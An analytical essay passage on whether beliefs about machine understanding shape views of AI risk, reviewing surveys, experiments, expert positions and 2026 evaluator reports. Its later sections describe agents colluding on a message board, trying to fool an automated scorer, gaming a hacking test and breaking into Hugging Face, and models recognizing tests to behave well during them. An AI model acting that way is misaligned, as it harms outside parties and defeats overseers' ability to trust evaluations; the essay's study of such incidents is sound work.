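Someone could agree with the statement about catastrophe because they think machines understand too little, while someone like Hinton could agree because he thinks machines understand so much. If these two kinds of respondent were equally common, the correlation would be about zero, even if every one of them had based their answer on how much they think machines understand. So the survey counts against the idea that people who believe machines understand are generally much more afraid, but it doesn't show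 that this belief has no influence on individuals.

The statement about understanding is also hard to interpret. It concerns a model that could exist one day, so a researcher who thought GPT-3 understood nothing could still agree with it. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt. *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models*, a later survey by Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, asked 303 researchers from several fields about intelligence. The three criteria these researchers agreed on most were generalization, adaptability and reasoning, none of which obviously requires conscious experience. If NLP researchers think of understanding in the same way, most of the 51% probably meant functional understanding. Some of the other 49% may have thought that understanding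 requires consciousness.

"Plausible" is just as vague. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that it might mean a chance of at least 1%, or only that something isn't impossible.

The even split over understanding may also depend on who replied. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified. The 58% of respondents who lived in the United States were more likely to believe that a text-only model could understand language than those in Europe (61% versus 31%). All of them answered before ChatGPT was released, and so before the systems that changed Bengio's mind.

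### Tools or agents?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They rated nine statements, mainly about goals and control, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The answers fell into two clusters. Experts who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

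The table gives the overall share who agreed with five of the statements, followed by the average rating in each professional group.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
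| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups hardly differ on whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, which is a step in Hinton's argument. They differ much more on whether people could turn such a system off anyway, and on whether today's methods can lead to AGI. An academic could accept most of what Hinton says about subgoals and still be calm, either from believing that people could turn the system off or from expecting AGI to require some future invention.

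None of the nine statements mentions understanding. Field took them from 42 earlier interviews in which AI experts responded to standard arguments for existential risk. A language model extracted the main objections, and Field turned the top nine into statements. If many of those experts had objected that machines don't really understand, the objection would probably have made the list. Its absence is mild evidence that experts don't see understanding as their main disagreement. But the standard arguments are largely about goals and control, so it's not surprising that the replies were too.

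Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety research. Among all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's point about survival and power as subgoals. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That might help, but concern could equally be the cause of the knowledge, since people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject.

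The sample is too small to support much more than this. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% answered. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship program that Field belonged to. Their nine average ratings are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

How many researchers count as worried also depends heavily on which question they are asked. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which roughly 40% put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. In another large survey of AI researchers, only about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. These results can all be right, because someone can take a 10% risk of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about a harm that is already happening.

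### An assistant that enjoys a cool breeze

Unlike a survey that finds which opinions go together, an experiment can show whether changing one opinion changes another. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults. Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary office assistant that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarizes information. The researchers varied whether Corion was described as autonomous, meaning it governs itself, and whether it was described as sentient, meaning it can sense and feel.

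The autonomous Corion turned itself on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, then stopped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and stayed content long afterwards. In the contrasting versions, Corion couldn't turn itself on or felt nothing. Participants then rated how much of a mind Corion had and how much they agreed that AI in general may be harmful, for example to future generations.

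The first experiment, with 254 people, tested only autonomy, and the second, with 256, tested only sentience. Each description raised perceived harm by about half a point on a seven-point scale. These effects are small, with a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group) of 0.28 for autonomy and 0.32 for sentience. With a *d* of 0.28, a randomly chosen person who read about the autonomous Corion has about a 58% chance of giving a higher harm rating than one who read about the other Corion, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

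In these results, sentience seems slightly more alarming than autonomy. But people who read that Corion had feelings also rated its autonomy 37 points higher on a 100-point scale, although the text hadn't mentioned autonomy. They may have been reacting to the autonomy they assumed it had.

The last two experiments separated the two traits by telling every participant about both, in all four combinations. With 741 people in the third experiment and 1,451 in the fourth, sentience no longer had a detectable effect on perceived harm. Autonomy still did, but in the larger experiment it explained only about 0.3% of the variation in answers, equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.11. Neither trait made much difference, though the direction of the results supports Pauketat and colleagues' conclusion that autonomy makes AI seem more threatening than sentience does.

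Describing Corion as sentient did far more than describing it as autonomous to make people credit it with a mind, which the researchers measured with questions about thinking and feeling. In the fourth experiment, sentience explained about half of the variation in those ratings, and autonomy about a tenth. Yet the sentient Corion didn't make AI seem more harmful, which it should have done if crediting a machine with a mind were itself frightening.

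Perceived harm also didn't lead to support for bans on advanced AI. Autonomy never changed that support. Sentience increased it in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the news may have affected the third experiment, which they ran after ChatGPT's release. Another possibility they raise is that separating sentience from autonomy so explicitly may have conflicted with what people already believed about sentient machines.

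These experiments come closest to testing conscious understanding and agency. They don't test functional understanding, because Corion could do the same office work in every version. A direct test would keep Corion's feelings and independence the same and vary how well it understood the work. In one version it might solve a new kind of problem, and in the other it might give a fluent answer that missed the point. Hinton would expect readers to find the first Corion more threatening, while Marcus would worry more about an office that relied on the second.

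Many participants had also probably formed opinions about AI before the experiment, and reading a page about a fictional machine was unlikely to change those opinions much. In a 2023 national survey that Pauketat and colleagues cite, 48% of American adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction.

### Human-like words and frightening facts

Bender's claim that human-like words mislead people about machines implies that an article's wording should affect what readers think of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this between January and May 2026. They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy, and edited each into two versions with the same facts but different wording. In one version they wrote that nobody fully understands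 how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other they referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of these versions. A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. After the researchers removed people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained, including 97 in this "Doomsday" group.

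Hou and colleagues analyzed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of an effect means the data were ten times more likely if the effect exists than if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no effect.

The study compared the human-like and plain versions on 13 measures, including whether people might lose control of AI, who is responsible when it causes harm, and whether it is good for society. When results for language models and recommendation systems were combined, the evidence favored no difference on 12 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was also inconclusive.

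People who read the frightening articles did become more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). But the result on loss of control, the danger Hinton stresses most, was again inconclusive. The result for society is more reliable than the one for safety testing because the researchers asked the same question before and after the reading. For safety testing they asked different questions each time, always in the same order, so differences between the questions might explain some of the change.

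Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether readers of the human-like version came away thinking that AI understands more. They did ask everyone to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after the reading, and counted the human-like expressions in these descriptions. The two versions probably didn't differ in their effect on the descriptions, though the evidence was weak when the researchers combined both technologies. The edited wording may not have changed anyone's idea of what AI is, in which case the experiment can't show whether changing people's minds about whether AI understands would make them more afraid.

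The link may also run in the opposite direction, with alarm leading people to talk about AI as though it had a mind. People who had read the frightening articles used more human-like expressions in their descriptions afterwards than before, but the evidence for this is weak, with a Bayes factor of only 2.7.

The result is evidence against the idea that a few pages of careless wording noticeably change readers' opinions about AI. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of reading for years that chatbots think, know and hallucinate, and the researchers say small effects could build up over time or matter across a large population.

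### When a human-like adviser seems less risky

People may react differently when an AI system behaves like a person in conversation with them. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave an AI financial adviser various human-like features and had 1,256 people use it. "Risk" here means the perceived risk of following the adviser's recommendations, so the study is relevant to overtrust rather than to a machine takeover.

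They distinguished cognitive trust, which is confidence that an adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which comes from a feeling that it is warm and cares. Participants who found the adviser more human-like tended to trust it more in both ways, and through that trust they saw less risk in its advice. Describing Corion as independent made AI in general seem slightly more harmful, but a human-like manner made this adviser's recommendations seem safer.

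How risky a human-like adviser seemed depended on what people knew about finance. A more human-like adviser seemed more competent, and therefore less risky, to people who knew little, but riskier to people who knew a lot. Reani and colleagues cite a similar split in an earlier experiment by Kim and McGill, who put human eyes on gambling machines. The eyes made gambling seem riskier to people who felt powerless and less risky to people who felt powerful.

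The statistical model starts with how human-like each participant found the adviser, which the researchers could influence but not assign. Participants who already trusted the adviser might have found it more human-like for that reason, so trust could be the cause rather than the effect. An adviser can also seem human without seeming to understand finance, although cognitive trust is fairly close to believing that it understands.

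If Reani and colleagues have the order right, human-like design most reassures the people who are least able to recognize bad financial advice. It can make them less cautious even if the adviser understands money no better.

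## Whether understanding is the right question

Despite the weak correlations in the surveys, some people's view of the danger could still depend entirely on whether models understand. One way to find them is to ask whether a person's estimate of the danger would change if they changed their mind only about understanding. If so, understanding is a crux for that person; otherwise, no argument about understanding will settle their disagreements about risk.

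| Person | Do language models understand? | How dangerous is AI? | Would a new answer to the first question change the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | Usually a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe | Partly. He might expect superintelligence later, but would still fear capable agents. |
| Douglas Hofstadter | In 2023, more than he had thought possible | Machines may soon eclipse us | Yes, because understanding made the date seem close. |
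| Yoshua Bengio | He speaks only of "the appearance of reasoning" | Very | No. Imitation that does the same work worries him as much. |
| Yann LeCun | "Sort of" | Not very | Probably not. He wants to build machines that understand more and expects to keep them safe. |
| John Searle | No | Only if people misuse it | Yes. A conscious machine could have motives of its own. |
| Emily Bender | No | People trust text that has no mind behind it | Largely, since the trust would be less mistaken. |
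| Gary Marcus | Superficially at best | Extinction is very unlikely, lesser disasters are not | Partly. He would expect fewer errors, but he raised his estimate to 3% because of Elon Musk. |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | He doesn't dispute that they grasp what people want | It could kill everyone | No. He doubts that they will care. |
| Andrew Ng | To some extent | Extinction is far-fetched | No. He already agrees with Hinton about understanding. |

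The last column is partly guesswork, since we can't know how Hinton's career would have gone if he had thought less of ChatGPT. But these people have given their reasons, so we can see which ones they would lose if they changed their minds about whether language models understand.

Searle, Hofstadter and Bender are the clearest examples of people whose views of AI's danger depend on whether it understands, but they mean different things by understanding. Proof that a computer could feel pain would have undermined Searle's reassurance. But it wouldn't make a chatbot's legal advice more accurate, so Bender could still tell courts to refuse it.

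### Andrew Ng agreed with Hinton and stayed calm

Ng is a computer scientist who used to lead Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In 2023 he and Hinton recorded a conversation about the risks of AI. They wanted researchers to reach a consensus like the one among climate scientists. According to AIM's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, they discussed the field's urgent need to settle whether chatbots understand, because a shared answer would bring researchers closer together on the risks.

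Hinton and Ng already agreed that language models have some understanding. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng wrote that whether they understand is a philosophical question because there is no agreed scientific test for understanding. But he was comfortable saying that they understand the world "to some extent". He had been impressed by Othello-GPT and by the fact that a model trained to follow instructions in English can often follow them in other languages.

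The agreement didn't extend to the risks. That June, after Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement about extinction, Ng had written in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of it. He accepted that AI could be biased or inaccurate, put people out of work and concentrate power. Because he respected some of the signatories, he felt obliged to keep an open mind and went to talk to people who were worried.

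In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, Ng recounts what people told him about the dangers of AI. They described criminals using AI to make a bioweapon, and an AI wiping people out without noticing, as people have wiped out other species. Ng found the arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and thought they came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he couldn't prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to destroy us.

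It was fair to ask for details, but the comparison with aliens is weaker. The leading AI companies are openly spending billions of dollars to build machines that can do anything a person can, and nobody is making a similar effort to bring aliens here. A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng listed the rewards for spreading alarm, such as attention, investment and laws that burden competitors. He sensibly added that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter more.

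Hinton and Ng shared a stage in Las Vegas in August 2026, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped their test environments. Hinton called the escapes scary. He estimated that AI would be smarter than people at everything within "the next few to 20 years", then added "probably less", according to The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*.

Ng acknowledged the security risks but objected to the story that AI is turning into "a separate species" that could take over the world. He said that people have decades of context from conversations and from knowing their own businesses, and that he saw no plausible way for AI to catch up "for many decades" (Buntz, 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*).

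Context is different from understanding. A brilliant new accountant understands accounting but knows nothing about the firm, and learns about it over a few months by reading files and asking colleagues. An AI agent with access to the same files could learn some of this in an afternoon, so Ng's "many decades" looks doubtful. But that argument is about what machines will be able to do, and Ng and Hinton can have it without mentioning understanding.

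Two people are a tiny sample, but Hinton and Ng are the two who had hoped that agreeing about understanding would help. Ng's example shows that a person can accept Hinton's view of understanding and reject his alarm, as the Google physicist Adam Brown largely does. Conversely, Tyler Cowen objects to Hinton's view but thinks a machine quite unlike us could be just as dangerous.

### How one belief can raise the risk and lower it again

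Some simple arithmetic shows why a verdict on understanding predicts so little. Suppose that losing control of AI catastrophically requires a system able to cause the catastrophe, goals that conflict with ours, and a failure of whatever people do to stop it. Then:

risk = chance of sufficient ability × chance of conflicting goals × chance that control fails

Estimating each chance means assuming that the earlier conditions hold. The third, for example, is the chance that people fail to control a system that is already capable and hostile. That may be much higher than the chance that they fail to control today's chatbots.

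Someone who thinks language models only recombine text might, to use invented numbers, put the chance of sufficient ability at 0.2 and the other two chances at 0.3 each. Their estimate of the risk would then be 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.8%.

Suppose the same person becomes convinced that models understand, and raises the chance of sufficient ability to 0.8. The risk quadruples to 7.2%, as Hinton's argument would suggest. But a system that understands people also understands what they want. If that makes it easier to build one that does what they want, the person might cut the chance of conflicting goals from 0.3 to 0.075. The risk then returns to 1.8% (0.8 × 0.075 × 0.3).

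Someone can completely change their mind about machines and still arrive at the same risk estimate. The result depends on how much they lower the chance of conflicting goals. Lowering it only to 0.15 gives a risk of 3.6%, while lowering it to 0.03 gives 0.7%, well below the original estimate. Robert Wright would want to raise the last factor too, because a machine that can read the people supervising it should be harder to control. Doubling that factor to 0.6 doubles the total risk.

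The effect also depends on a person's earlier estimates. If someone already puts the chance of sufficient ability at 0.9, deciding that models understand can raise their estimate of the risk by at most a ninth. More people should be in that position after the mathematical proofs of 2026 than in 2022, so deciding that models understand ought to change fewer estimates than it once did. It also changes little for someone who puts the chance of conflicting goals at one in 10,000, because even quadrupling their estimate of the risk would leave it very small.

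This formula applies only to loss of control. More understanding mostly increases the danger of misuse, unless the model also gets better at refusing harmful requests. It reduces the danger of ordinary error as long as people keep checking the model's work.

### Competence, agency, values and access

Stuart Russell thinks competence is what we should worry about. In *Human Compatible*, he imagines a program that will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity if somebody runs it. He observes that nobody would change their prediction about what will happen to humanity if they learned that running the program will also make the computer conscious.

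David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness, came to a similar view in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*. He argued that if people build a machine as intelligent as they are, they will probably then build one that is somewhat more intelligent. That machine will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design an even more intelligent one, and so on until machines are far beyond us. Searle would deny that any of these machines was really intelligent. Chalmers avoided this objection by defining intelligence, for this argument, only by how a system behaves. He reasoned that machines that produced apparently superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent.

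Chalmers and Russell show convincingly that an AI doesn't need conscious understanding to be dangerous. They don't show the same for functional understanding, the ability to use information correctly in new situations, because that ability is a large part of competence. Asking whether an AI is competent is therefore mostly a clearer way of asking whether it has functional understanding.

Asking what a model can do is clearer than asking whether it understands, because people can measure competence one task at a time. That competence turns out to be uneven. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR published results from testing Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had been beyond every public model METR evaluated before it (METR, 2026). It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research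 task. There is no useful yes-or-no answer to whether a system like that understands software.

Competence alone doesn't make a system do anything. Bengio's Scientist AI is a bet that a very competent system will be much safer if it has no goals. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI also focus mainly on agency and values. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) predicts extinction on the grounds that machines can go far beyond human ability, superintelligent ones will very probably pursue goals, those goals will very probably be wrong, and building such machines would be lethal. Few people are more alarmed about AI than this group, but none of these points is about understanding.

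Specialists also disagree about how bad a machine's values would have to be to cause a catastrophe. Subramani (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90% sure that today's AI does roughly what its developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If so, he thinks there is an 80% chance that this will stay true up to early superintelligence. Together these give a 72% chance that AI will still mostly do what people intend at that point. Even then, he puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%, because of what AI might do in the few other cases. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that he didn't accept that last step. Both can assume that the machines understand their instructions.

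Danger also depends on access, meaning what people let a system reach. A mediocre system that runs a power grid can do more harm than a brilliant one cut off from the outside world, which was Marcus's point about the idiot with the nuclear codes. Access is also the easiest of the four to change, since a company can take away an agent's password today but nobody knows how to guarantee its values.

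The best question to ask depends on who is arguing. Ng and Hinton disagree mainly about how competent machines will become, while Matthew Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree about which values training produces. Discussing access would not help either pair much, and none of the four needs to change his mind about understanding to resolve these disagreements.

### What evaluators measure

People who assess the danger professionally ask similar questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers capability, propensity and deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive bad tendencies that the company hasn't noticed. It also argues that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the problems that remain. These three claims correspond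 quite closely to ability, goals and control in the formula.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to a blog post on the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They thought the company's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

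The review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers' disagreement with the company is therefore more informative than their agreement.

If the models of July 2026 pose a low risk because their ability is limited, we can infer little about the risk from their successors, since developers are working hard to remove that limit. If the chance of sufficient ability goes from 1% to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 50 times larger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reports signs of growing ability in its assessment of a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe in this way, but thought they might already have crossed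 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Evaluators may rely on ability partly because they know how to test it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved a model's values or only taught it to do well on the tests. Understanding could therefore still be relevant even though evaluators rarely ask about it by name. METR, for example, measured part of functional understanding when it recorded that Mythos 5 misread nuanced instructions.

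### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good case for comparing these questions, because independent investigators read what the agents wrote during the attack. Cotra and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program by using a specified weakness, then hand in a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness didn't let anyone in. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed traces of the others and began leaving messages. "We've found other agents!"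 one of them wrote in its reasoning. Their message board eventually held more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted them and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the flags were obtained. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had got the flag the wrong way. They spent days trying to fool that check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked.

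According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

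There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact what they published. Their account of the agents' motives also depends on the agents' written reasoning. The evidence is still far better than it is for most such incidents.

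We can also apply the crux test to the event by changing one thing at a time and asking whether the attack would still have happened.

The break-in required both competence and a stubborn kind of agency. Less competent agents couldn't have done it, and an agent that reported "this task seems impossible" and stopped would have harmed nobody, however skilled it was. OpenAI's name for the main model includes the phrase "highly persistent".

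Different values would also have been enough to prevent the incident. The agents already knew that what they were doing was wrong, so explaining it again would probably have changed little. They needed to give that knowledge more weight than getting a passing score, which is why many AI safety researchers regard the incident as a failure of alignment.

Security specialists mostly blame access for the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it, and they expect extra spending by companies to do more good on control than on alignment. But they don't think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They also admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. This matters for the formula because the chance that control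 fails depends on how companies behave as well as on what is technically possible.

For preventing this particular attack, Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case, since isolating the agents properly would have been much easier than giving them better values. For predicting what such agents will do elsewhere, the readiness of nearly all of them to join in is more worrying than the hole they got through. A company can close the hole, but the agents would take the same readiness into their next job. (The agents on the board weren't a random sample, though. Many had impossible tasks, and they were encouraging one another.)

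Slightly more understanding would have prevented the agents' break-in at Hugging Face but hidden their cheating. They would have known that nobody was checking how they got the flags, so they would have submitted them and left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have received excellent but meaningless scores. With much less understanding, the agents would have been harmless.

Hinton can therefore cite the attack as proof of how much these systems understand, and Marcus can point to the same agents' confusion about their own test. Both would be right, but they would still have to agree on what to do about agents that attack other companies' computers.

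### Two things only understanding can tell us

Understanding is still useful for judging danger. Developers can test a model in thousands of situations, but its users will put it into millions, and past results alone don't show what it will do in the untested ones. Knowing why the model succeeded in the tests helps predict that. For example, the network trained on the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan lacked a reliable map, and anyone who knew this could have predicted that detours would cause trouble.

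The same goes for good behavior. A model might refuse to help with a poisoning because it recognizes phrases its developers penalized in training, or because it can work out that someone would die. Both kinds of model could get the same score on a safety test, but one that only recognizes phrases will fail when a poisoner rewords the request. This is the strongest part of Marcus's case for machines that understand more. But in the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 attacked even when it could say who would be harmed, so researchers also have to find out whether a model uses what it understands.

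Understanding also affects how much a developer can learn from a safety test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency. A safe model passes the test 99% of the time, while a dangerous model that can't tell it is being tested passes only 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. But if a dangerous model usually recognizes the test and behaves safely during it, it might pass 95% of the time. Then a pass barely lowers the chance, from 10% to 9.6%.

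Anthropic lists this among the weaknesses of its assessment and concedes that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. The opposite error is also dangerous, because a model may do real damage if it mistakes the real internet for a simulation, as Claude models were led to do in the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated.

When a model is being tested, the useful question is whether it represents that fact and whether this changes what it does. A general verdict that models do or don't understand doesn't help answer it. Researchers can study the question much as they studied Othello-GPT's representation of the board, by altering the internal activity that corresponds to "this is a test" and seeing whether the model still behaves well.
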